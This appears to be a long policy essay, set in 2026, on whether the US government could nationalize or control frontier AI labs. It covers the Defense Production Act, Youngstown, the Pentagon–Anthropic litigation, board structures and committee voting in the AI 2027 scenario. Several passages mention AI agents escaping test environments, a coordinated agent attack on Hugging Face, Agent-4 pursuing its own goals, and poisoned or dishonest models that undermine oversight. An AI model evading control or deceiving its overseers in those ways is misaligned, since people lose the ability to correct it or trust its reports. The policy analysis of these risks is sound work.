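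A second shock, in July, did not change much. Hundreds of coordinated AI agents running on OpenAI's systems were involved in an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Raw Story reports that this deepened officials' fear of AI operating outside human control. By September, Wiles, Bessent and others were meeting almost every day to discuss risks and safeguards, but Trump remained committed to speeding up AI development.

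Aschenbrenner could reply that Mythos was a mild version of his trigger. The company that built it held it back and helped the government look for flaws, so officials had a cooperative supplier and nobody was harmed. An attack on the power grid using a stolen copy would have been a much stronger test of his forecast.

### A lab that runs out of money

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed a different route to a takeover in a Guardian essay, reposted on Schneier on Security in August 2026. They think OpenAI and Anthropic may never make a lasting profit. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses most of its value within months, the best models are similar, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only slightly worse.

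If investors gave up on the two companies, the government would take them over and split each in two. Research and product development would go to something like a national lab under congressional oversight, while the data centers would become regulated utilities. Executives and investors would get no large payouts, and researchers would earn civil service pay.

AI companies may not earn enough to justify their spending. *After the AI Crash*, a policy report from March 2026, cites an estimate by J.P. Morgan analysts that the industry will invest $5 trillion in infrastructure over five years and need $650 billion in annual revenue to justify it. The consultancy Bain puts the revenue needed at $2 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $17 billion in 2025. Not everyone who expects a crash concludes that the state should own the labs. *After the AI Crash* recommends a new regulator and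 utility-style rules. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does support state ownership, arguing that if taxpayers rescue the industry, they should get ownership in return, unlike in the bank bailouts of 2008.

Neither company had failed by early December 2026, so this trigger remains untested. Unlike a frightening capability, which gives the state a strong reason to take over a lab that would be very expensive to buy, a bankruptcy makes the lab cheap but suggests that its technology is worth less than people thought. A lab in the middle of an intelligence explosion would probably not be short of investors.

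The plan might also cause the new public lab to lose its lead. Schneier and Sanders want it to make AI useful to society and to give up on AGI, which they consider fanciful. Many of its best researchers could earn far more elsewhere, and Schneier and Sanders accept that some would leave. If Google or a Chinese company kept pursuing AGI, the state would own two famous labs but not the leading one.

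One reader of Schneier on Security saw no need for a bailout because somebody would buy the failed lab's assets. Another expected foreign buyers to step in if Americans didn't, and a third replied that the US government would use that prospect to justify buying everything itself. The third outcome seems the most likely to lead to government control, because a foreign bid for a bankrupt lab's models and staff would immediately turn a financial problem into a security problem.

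### The public argument over nationalization

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the government to act without waiting for a crash. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, and adds that the public can't see into the labs to judge whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors. He also attacks an Anthropic-backed bill that would let regulators block a model if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking releases doesn't make smaller harms lawful.

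Many readers took the column for a bailout proposal. They assumed he wanted the government to pay the owners large sums, as France did when it nationalized companies in the 1980s. He answered in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He sees the issue as sovereignty, meaning whether the public or a few rich men rule, and the Defense Production Act as the means of taking control.

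Ackerman is right that the public has very little say over systems that could affect everyone's safety. But a seizure under that law would give the President control of the labs. Ackerman also objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, and nationalization by presidential order would complete that process unless Congress set up a more accountable arrangement at the same time.

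In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, June 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization, in which he includes equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that markets find out what works by letting firms try different things. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, and he thinks innovation, competition and free speech would all suffer. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulation.

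Thierer's argument is strongest while several labs are close together and nobody knows which approach will win. It gets weaker if one lab pulls far ahead, because little competition is left to protect. It is also stronger against public ownership than against the limited powers that most of the triggers call for, because a government can stop a dangerous release without choosing a technical approach.

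Thierer and Sacks were both criticizing a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the public half of the big AI companies. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that Sanders wants the government to be able to block harmful decisions as well as collect profits. If the government's shares carried half the votes, neither it nor the other shareholders could overrule the other. Trump spoke favorably of a "partnership" in which Americans might receive dividends, though dividends alone would give the government no control over the companies. Officials had discussed voluntary transfers of shares with executives including OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had first pitched the idea in early 2025.

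Sacks opposes nationalization because he fears a "corporate-government fusion" in which the state uses AI to watch people and rewrite history. But he blames the labs for making the idea popular. Altman and Amodei had predicted massive job losses and later began to retract those predictions, but Sacks wrote that they had already damaged public trust. He joked that he could almost support the Sanders bill as a "stupidity tax". Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, said that those who wanted to nationalize the labs had the momentum and that he had been warning other chief executives for six months, according to Fortune (2026).

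Sacks has a point about public anger. A company that tells voters it will take their jobs should expect them to want a share of the company. The Mythos episode suggests that warnings about security have a different effect. Anthropic told officials early what its model could do, and for the first two months they mostly asked for more access. If they had learned about it from an attack instead, they would have had less time to think and more reason to distrust the company. If Sacks's remark leads other labs to keep quiet about dangerous capabilities, officials will learn of them later and may have to choose between a hurried takeover and none at all.

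## Does the US government have the power to take over a lab?

Ackerman's plan to confiscate the AI companies and the merger in AI 2027 both rely on the Defense Production Act. The Act gives the President a lot of influence over what a company sells and who gets it first, but it no longer lets him take the company. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that the original 1950 law included a power to requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with others over wages, prices and labor disputes.

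### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Act now has three parts, Titles I, III and VII. Title I contains the compulsory powers. With a priority order, the government can make a company accept a federal contract and fill it before other customers' orders, though the government still has to pay. If the Pentagon needed a large computing cluster for a month, it could make a cloud company serve it first, and a startup that had booked the same month would have to wait. Willful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, which is too small to matter to an AI company, and up to a year in prison, which might worry its chief executive.

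Title I also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who gets them at all. Presidents have rarely used this power since the Cold War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government has no other way to meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The most advanced AI chips would probably qualify.

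Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the President offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies that expand production of critical goods, which could include data centers and power plants. Companies can decline. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, and it must pass a separate law to allow purchases or subsidies of more than $50 million to fix one industrial shortfall. The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, which is about 3% of the cost of the trillion-dollar cluster that Aschenbrenner expects by 2030.

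Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets competitors make government-approved voluntary agreements to cooperate in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Labs could use such an agreement to pool chips or plan a joint project, and could cite it in their defense if sued. Title VII also lets the government demand information from industry, a power President Biden used for his 2023 reporting rule for large training runs.

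| Power | Computing capacity | Models | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Can put the government first in line at a cloud company | Can demand a model the lab already sells, but forcing it to train a different one is untested | Can't make anyone take or keep a job |
| Allocation | Can probably steer chips and data center time to a chosen user | Arguable, if trained weights count as technical information | No |
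| Financing | Can help pay for new data centers | Can buy access | Can fund research jobs that people are free to refuse |
| Voluntary agreements | Labs can pool chips if they all agree | Labs can share models if they all agree | Labs can lend each other staff who are willing |

The Act explicitly excludes employment contracts from priority orders, so the government can order a lab to deliver a service but can't order a particular researcher to do the work. The Act is less clear about models. Its definition of materials includes technical information that goes with a product, and government lawyers could argue that this covers a model's weights.

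### Is the Act still in force?

Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. Congress usually renews them as part of larger bills. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that a stopgap spending law signed on September 2 keeps agencies funded until December 11 and extended some other expiring authorities. *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that money under the Act was still going to energy projects in late October. That suggests the financing powers survived, but it doesn't show whether the compulsory powers did, because money already in the Act's fund could still be spent after those powers expired.

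Congress has let the Defense Production Act lapse at least twice in the last 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in the fall of 2025. In a crisis, Congress could probably renew it within days, but the President would have to ask, and members might attach conditions. A few sections never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One of them covers voluntary agreements, so labs that wanted to cooperate could still do so during a lapse.

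A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but let the President use priority orders only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This might not restrain him much, since presidents often declare national emergencies. The bill's limit on controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market would matter more for AI. Such control could last only one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. The committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August.

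### Could the Act carry out the merger in AI 2027?

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down five rival projects and have most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. The Act could authorize part of this.

The Pentagon could give its contract with OpenBrain priority status, and under Commerce Department rules OpenBrain would pass that status on to its own suppliers. Cloud companies would have to serve OpenBrain first, and any rival that rented chips from them would soon run short. Chips that a lab owns and uses itself would be harder to obtain this way, because the same rules let a company refuse an order for something it produces only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. Google and Microsoft sell computing power to the public, so they could withhold only part of theirs.

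The President could try to get the rest through allocation, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests, but his legal position would be weaker without approval from Congress or the courts. A rival could argue that the Act exists to supply national defense and that the President was using it to favor one company in a commercial market. The government would reply that OpenBrain is the defense supplier.

Neither power lets the government force anyone to sell. If government-rated work fills a company's data center, the company still owns the building, collects the fees and gets its chips back when the order ends. The Act also gives the government no power to order a company to stop doing research, to cancel its shares or to move its chief executive to another firm. A hostile president could deprive the five rivals of computing power, but could not merge them without their consent.

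The merger is therefore more plausible as a deal made under threat. The President tells the rivals that he could use Title I to take most of their chips for years and tie them up in court, then offers them a voluntary agreement under Title VII, with antitrust protection and seats on the committee. If one of the five refused and sued, a judge might freeze the transfer for weeks while DeepCent was catching up.

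### The steel mills

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer left the companies' presidents in place and told them to run the mills for the government. In the terms used for AI labs, Truman took command of the mills but left their ownership and daily management mostly alone.

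The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. The majority held that a president's order must be authorized by an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized this one. The justices noted that two laws did allow seizures, including the Defense Production Act as it then stood, but the government admitted that it hadn't met their conditions.

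The other was the Selective Service Act of 1948, whose seizure clause is still in force. It lets the President take possession of a company's plant if the company refuses to fill an order for goods that Congress has approved exclusively for the armed forces. Congress had factories and mines in mind, and the government would have to persuade a court that an AI model is an "article" and a lab is a "facility". But the clause is closer to a real power of seizure than anything left in the Defense Production Act.

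Later courts have relied heavily on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the steel case. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when he acted against Congress's will. A priority order for computing power would fall in the first group. Replacing a lab's chief executive might well fall in the last, because Congress once gave presidents the power to requisition property and then let that power expire. The government could answer that Congress didn't forbid requisitions by letting the power expire, and judges might be more sympathetic if a Chinese superintelligence were weeks away.

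A lawful seizure would also be expensive. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, normally at market value. A lab worth $500 billion would cost 38 times as much as Congress has appropriated for the Defense Production Act since fiscal year 2020. Ackerman wants the owners to get nothing, which the Constitution doesn't permit as long as their property is worth something. The government usually owes a company nothing for limiting what it may release, so a president has a strong financial reason to prefer controlling a lab without owning it.

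Only Congress can appropriate the money to compensate a lab's owners. A president could partly get around this by seizing the lab first and leaving the owners to sue, because the Treasury pays court judgments from a permanent fund. But the president would still need legal authority to seize the lab, and a judge who found none could order the president to return it.

### Other ways to control a lab

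Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the President can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, then block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. He could use these powers to cut a lab off from foreign customers or investors. The Act gives him little power over a company whose owners and customers are American, though few leading labs fit that description completely.

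The June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that export controls are faster. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary court review, so a company has fewer ways to fight them. But export controls only limit who gets access to a technology, not what a lab trains next.

Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they can't classify a private lab's research. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because a special law makes design information secret no matter who produces it. Congress could pass a similar law for AI. Until it does, secrecy rules apply to a lab mainly through contracts the lab has chosen to sign. But once a lab depends on classified work, officials can threaten to revoke its clearances.

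They can also threaten to stop buying, which sounds mild but became the government's main weapon in its dispute with Anthropic.

### What the Pentagon demanded

Anthropic was a trusted supplier until early 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

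That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI could do. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department didn't want weapons that operated without human involvement.

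Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products an adversary might sabotage, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. The judge later held this contradiction against the government.

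Hegseth never carried out the second threat, so no court has ruled on it. He could probably have made Anthropic accept a contract. But Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order if the customer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that the Act is broader than the rules, and that Anthropic had already relaxed its policy for the Pentagon.

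Much would also have depended on what "without restrictions" meant. The usage policy was only a contract clause. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so an order to drop the clause would have changed nothing in the software. An order to train a new model that no longer refused certain requests would have forced Anthropic to make something it had never sold. That is much harder to justify under a law about which customers a company must supply first.

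Anthropic refused on February 26, and Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" do what the Pentagon wanted. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on March 3. The following morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, whose memo had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

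### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued only that it couldn't trust the company.

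Anthropic lost on one point that matters for a takeover, its argument from *Youngstown* that the President had no power to order every agency to drop its products. Lin ruled that the company hadn't shown that he had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority, and she stressed that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked. *Youngstown* protects a company much better against being seized by a president than against losing the government as a customer.

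The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the exclusion 2–1 under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility.

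The two rulings mostly concern different measures. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but it can't make those contractors give up unrelated business with Anthropic. The ban on unrelated business was the greater danger to the company, which estimated that it would lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone if the measures returned.

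On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, with the request still pending, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

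The dispute is the closest thing to a real test of this power, but the government tried to cut ties with the lab rather than take it over. Hegseth could do this because he had other suppliers. If one lab were far ahead of the rest, banning its products would leave the armed forces with inferior AI, so of his two threats, only the threat to use the Defense Production Act would be worth making. There was a hint of this in 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos five weeks after the designation and several agencies were soon looking for ways to use it.

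In April, the appeals court was reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon during an ordinary war, and judges would probably be more reluctant during an intelligence explosion. Still, Judge Lin blocked the measures within weeks, and the Supreme Court decided the steel case in under two months while American troops were fighting in Korea.

### What if the researchers leave?

Even if the President overcame these obstacles and put a federal administrator in charge of a lab, its researchers could resign the same day. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back in charge within five days. Researchers might show similar solidarity against the government. Four days after Anthropic sued the Pentagon, employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities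 supporting Anthropic.

A government takeover might unintentionally drive out foreign nationals, who make up many of the researchers at American labs. A security clearance normally requires US citizenship, and the June export controls barred Anthropic's foreign employees from their own company's best models. The government can make exceptions, as it did for Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project. But Fermi had fled Fascist Italy and wanted to help, while a researcher from Beijing or Toronto might prefer to go home if the government seized their employer.

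According to the court record in the Anthropic case, a Claude model doesn't change after deployment, and Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down from outside. Officials with a copy and enough chips could therefore keep using it even if every researcher left. But they couldn't update it like ordinary software, because each improvement requires training a new model, and they would need people who know how to do that. Without them, the government's model might be out of date within a year as other labs kept advancing.

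Staff resignations become less of an obstacle as AI does more of the research, because a model that can train its own successor doesn't need hundreds of people to help it. By October 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain could lose most of its staff and hardly slow down. A president who waited could seize the lab with far less fear of resignations. He might also need less legal authority, since the government could copy the model to its own data centers without taking over the company.

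The few people who can tell whether the AI is safe become harder to replace. OpenBrain's small alignment team, for example, could still quit. The government could offer them a lot of money to stay, or let them choose their own working conditions, but it would also have to trust them. In court, the Pentagon's lawyers argued that Anthropic might deliver a deliberately "poisoned" version of Claude, and Judge Lin found no basis for the fear. That fear would be more reasonable after a hostile takeover, because the people who had trained the model might resent its new owners and know better than anyone how to hide something in it. More capable AI wouldn't necessarily help, since the AI itself would need checking.

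## Who makes the decisions in each branch?

A decision circle is the smallest group of people who can decide among themselves how to train and use the most capable AI. It may be smaller than the group with official authority. If a chief executive chose the other eight members of a nine-person board and they always vote with him, the circle contains only him. A circle can also include people with no official authority, such as the only engineers who know how to restart a training run.

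The table compares five groups of decision-makers. The first row describes OpenBrain, the leading lab in AI 2027, before the government sets up the Oversight Committee. "Unsaid" marks points that the source leaves open.

| Circle | Who sits | Who appoints and removes them | Who can veto | Who sees the records | Whose orders the AI obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-led company | Chief executive and senior managers | Normally the board picks the chief executive, who picks the rest; unsaid for OpenBrain | Normally the board; unsaid for OpenBrain | Leaders, security staff, the immediate team and a few dozen officials | Apparently the company's leaders, though the Spec is vague |
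| Omega Team | Chief executive and the researchers he chose | Chief executive appoints; removal unsaid | Unsaid | The team | The team's; unsaid whose if members disagree |
| AI 2027's first committee | OpenBrain's leaders and several officials, ten people in all | The White House creates the committee by contract; unsaid who picks or removes members | Nobody alone, since a majority decides | Unsaid | Officially as before, but Agent-4 has its own goals |
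| AI 2027's enlarged committee | Five to ten executives, and five to ten officials including the President | Unsaid | Every member, over changes to the Spec, if "full" sign-off means unanimity | All members, their staff and their AI assistants | The committee's formal orders, then project leaders', then other staff's |
| Aschenbrenner's Project | Unsaid, beyond government leadership and a core research team | Senate confirms key officials, if Congress takes his advice; removal unsaid | Unsaid, though allies might have to consent to some uses | Unsaid | A government chain of command; details unsaid |

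None of the authors explains how a member loses a seat, though anyone who can remove a member can usually influence how that member votes. Tegmark says the least about this. In his story, reprinted in Nautilus, the chief executive picks the Omegas for their brilliance, ambition and idealism, and they never seriously disagree. The excerpt ends with the Omegas running the world and the question of what they plan to do with it.

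The enlarged committee in AI 2027 has the most detailed rules, but its members would struggle to use their right to read the logs. AI 2027 has OpenBrain running 400,000 copies of its best model in early 2028, each thinking 75 times as fast as a person. If twenty members each had fifty people reading logs, each reader would have to follow 400 copies, which together think as much as 30,000 people. The members therefore need AI assistants to read for them, and the logs protect them from each other only if those assistants are honest.

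Aschenbrenner gives the least detail, because his case for government command rests on institutions that already exist. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government. He writes in Situational Awareness that the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to what happened at OpenAI in November 2023.

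### November 2023 at OpenAI

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI at the time, and investors had no votes on it. Its six directors were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chairman and president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

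The board had the formal authority to fire Altman. But Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered to hire him, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many also stood to lose money, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Sutskever signed the letter too and wrote that he regretted his part in the firing. The board went through two interim chief executives in three days and agreed on Tuesday night to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

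The four directors had barely enough votes. If Sutskever had changed his mind on Thursday instead of Monday, the board would have split 3–3. Their larger problem was that they controlled neither the staff nor the computers, so several hundred employees and Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, were effectively decision-makers too.

Aschenbrenner's verdict on that board is fair, but it doesn't follow that a government would have done better. If a president had found a way to fire Altman, employees would have sent much the same letter. In AI 2027, the White House drops its plan to replace OpenBrain's chief executive after the employees protest.

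### Who can overrule a chief executive today?

OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation held 26% of the shares after the reorganization, slightly less than Microsoft, so its control comes from special voting rights.

The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company have mostly the same members. OpenAI's page lists eight foundation directors, including Altman. The foundation later added two executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. It then appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked for the government's AI standards center, to its own board only. If nobody has left, the foundation's board now has eleven members and the company's has nine. Five company directors could presumably fire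 Altman. If they refused, six foundation directors could replace them with directors who would fire him.

The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Altman left the committee in 2024, and Fortune (2025) reported that people saw his departure as making the committee more independent. Kolter has since testified that the committee twice made a formal request to delay a model's release, and that its requests for more information caused other delays. He said the company hadn't pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by critics of OpenAI's reorganization, calls this testimony encouraging.

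The same review casts doubt on whether the committee can supervise the company properly. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff for the job. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. Outsiders still don't know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments.

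It is also unclear whether the committee could have stopped Agent-4. The vote in AI 2027 is about using a model inside the company, not releasing it. OpenAI's committee can halt a release and has a right of approval over safety and security matters, but OpenAI hasn't published what those matters include. If they don't include internal use, the committee would have had no say over Agent-4 while it was designing its successor. OpenAI also hasn't confirmed that the foundation would keep its powers after a stock market listing, which is reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain pointed out in an earlier update that the foundation has the exclusive right to appoint company directors, but its right to remove them isn't exclusive.

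At Anthropic, the board can dismiss Dario Amodei, and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust can therefore resist a few unhappy investors, but probably not opposition from nearly all of them.

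Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind but answers to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet. The board can replace Pichai, but Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held about half of shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. If they agree, they can in practice choose the board.

Elon Musk is probably the hardest AI lab leader to overrule. His AI company, xAI, became part of SpaceX in February 2026. He runs SpaceX and has long held most of its shareholder votes, so he could soon vote out directors who fired him.

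These differences would matter to a government that wanted a new chief executive at the leading lab. At OpenAI it could try to persuade five directors, one of them a retired general. At SpaceX it would have to persuade Musk to replace himself, or find a legal way to force him out.

### Who comes in and who drops out

When the government steps in, its officials may want the same things as the company's leaders. In AI 2027, the first committee includes senior Defense Department officials. According to a summary by Kokotajlo et al., the officials on the committee and OpenBrain's leaders all stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. An official whose department relies on Agent-4 for hacking has much the same reason to keep it running as an executive who sells it. Someone from the health department or the Treasury might have been a better check.

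Security services get involved before policymakers do, and they influence who can take part in decisions. In both AI 2027 and Aschenbrenner's forecast, they vet the staff and watch the building. They can affect the next training run without having a vote on it, by excluding a critic from the discussion.

The merger brings in the chief executives of rival labs, but their positions aren't equally valuable. Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that the people who have thought least about superintelligence end up with titles and powers that will hardly matter a few months later. A say over the Spec is more valuable than control of the sales division, which an executive might bargain hard for only to find that the AI soon runs it.

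OpenAI's charter contains a promise that could make such a merger easier. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI is supposed to stop competing and start helping it. Not For Private Gain asks the company to confirm that the promise still stands and explain how it would work. Directors who took the promise seriously could accept a merger that an ordinary board would reject, but they would first have to decide that the other project was careful enough, and OpenBrain's rivals doubt that OpenBrain is.

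Directors lose influence because the committee makes the most important decisions. AI 2027 hardly mentions OpenBrain's board except to compare it to the company's employees in September 2027. The board is nominally in charge of the company, and the employees are nominally in charge of their AIs, but neither group can follow the details. After October the directors could still approve the accounts, but they couldn't shut down Agent-4 if the committee had voted to keep it.

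Investors lose influence too, though they may become very rich. In the slowdown ending, some billionaires have become trillionaires by 2029, but none has as much power as the few people who control the AIs. Shares entitle investors to profits and perhaps to a vote on OpenBrain's directors, but the directors no longer command the AI.

Foreign staff often can't get the necessary clearances, and outside researchers lose access as secrecy grows. In July 2027, OpenBrain gives independent evaluators a week to test Agent-3-mini before its release. OpenBrain never releases Agent-4 to the public, so it doesn't have to show it to anyone before a release. The slowdown ending partly reverses this. Around the turn of 2028, hundreds more researchers join the outsiders who helped to expose Agent-4, but they get no seats on the committee and have influence only as long as its members want their advice.

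### Congress, courts and allies

Congress would have more power over Aschenbrenner's Project than over the committee in AI 2027, mainly because The Project needs trillions of dollars of public funds. Congress could attach conditions to that money or refuse the next payment. In AI 2027, OpenBrain can fund itself. Congress issues subpoenas in October 2027, but the only law it passes in response to the crisis gives displaced workers a few payments.

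Senate confirmation would be a limited check. Senators could reject a bad nominee or extract promises at a hearing, but once the official was in office, they couldn't remove him for breaking those promises unless the House impeached him first. They also might not find out that he had broken them, because most of the evidence would be secret.

Courts act only when somebody brings a case. In AI 2027, the rival companies have the best grounds to sue, but their leaders take seats on the committee instead. A researcher who lost her clearance might sue, but she would have trouble proving much about a secret program. The courts still have some influence because the committee expects judges, Congress and the public to react badly if it decides who wins the 2028 election, which is partly why both parties get equal access to the AI. That influence lasts only as long as the members believe a court could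 still force them to obey.

American allies have the least influence in AI 2027. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, before deploying them. But the company counts only external deployment, so the institute doesn't see the models OpenBrain uses internally. In August 2027, the US government gives its closest intelligence partners limited access to some isolated copies of Agent-3 because it may soon need their goodwill. European leaders demand a pause in October, but the committee has no obligation to act on their demand.

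Aschenbrenner wants allies to have a bigger role. The Quebec Agreement of 1943, which he takes as a model, gave Britain a formal veto over using the bomb. Britain consented to its use in July 1945, shortly before Hiroshima, and gave up the veto in 1948. By then the United States needed little British help with the bomb. Japan or South Korea might keep some leverage over The Project while it needed their parts of the chip supply chain, but probably not for much longer.

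### Six votes out of ten

A simple majority is more than half the votes, so it takes six members on a committee of ten, eight on one of fifteen and eleven on one of twenty. AI 2027's first committee votes 6–4 in both endings. If one member of the majority switched sides, the vote would tie, and if two did, the result would reverse.

*AI 2027* doesn't explain how the committee breaks a tie. Under the usual rules for meetings, a tied motion fails, so the outcome would depend on the wording. OpenBrain would have to stop using Agent-4 if the committee tied on a motion to keep using it, but would carry on if the committee tied on a motion to slow down. Whoever drafts the motion might therefore matter as much as the last undecided member. The chief executive, who proposes the compromise while pretending to be neutral, is well placed to draft the motion.

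The enlarged committee has between ten and twenty members, and the text is ambiguous about whether changes to the Spec need all of their votes or only a majority. The difference is large. Suppose that each member has a 95% chance of accepting a proposed change and that they decide independently:

- with ten members, the chance that all accept is 0.95^10, or about 60%
- with twenty members, it is 0.95^20, or about 36%

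Real members would negotiate, so a good proposal would do better than this. But under a unanimity rule, one holdout can block any change to the Spec. That protects an executive who fears that the President will put himself at the top of the chain of command. A member who benefited from a mistake in the Spec could also block its correction.

The Spec also affects people who have no vote. With the AI's help, the members discuss whether the Spec should balance everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans. Another option is a compromise that gives each member's views equal weight. The members mostly put these questions off, so for now the AI serves outsiders only as far as the committee tells it to.

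### Members who can dismiss other members

Counting seats is misleading when one member can fire others. The President can dismiss most executive branch officials, though not the Vice President. Suppose he can dismiss all the other officials on the enlarged committee, and they vote as he wants. The table shows how many executives he would then need for a simple majority.

| Executives | Officials, including the President | Votes needed | Executives he needs |
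|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | None |

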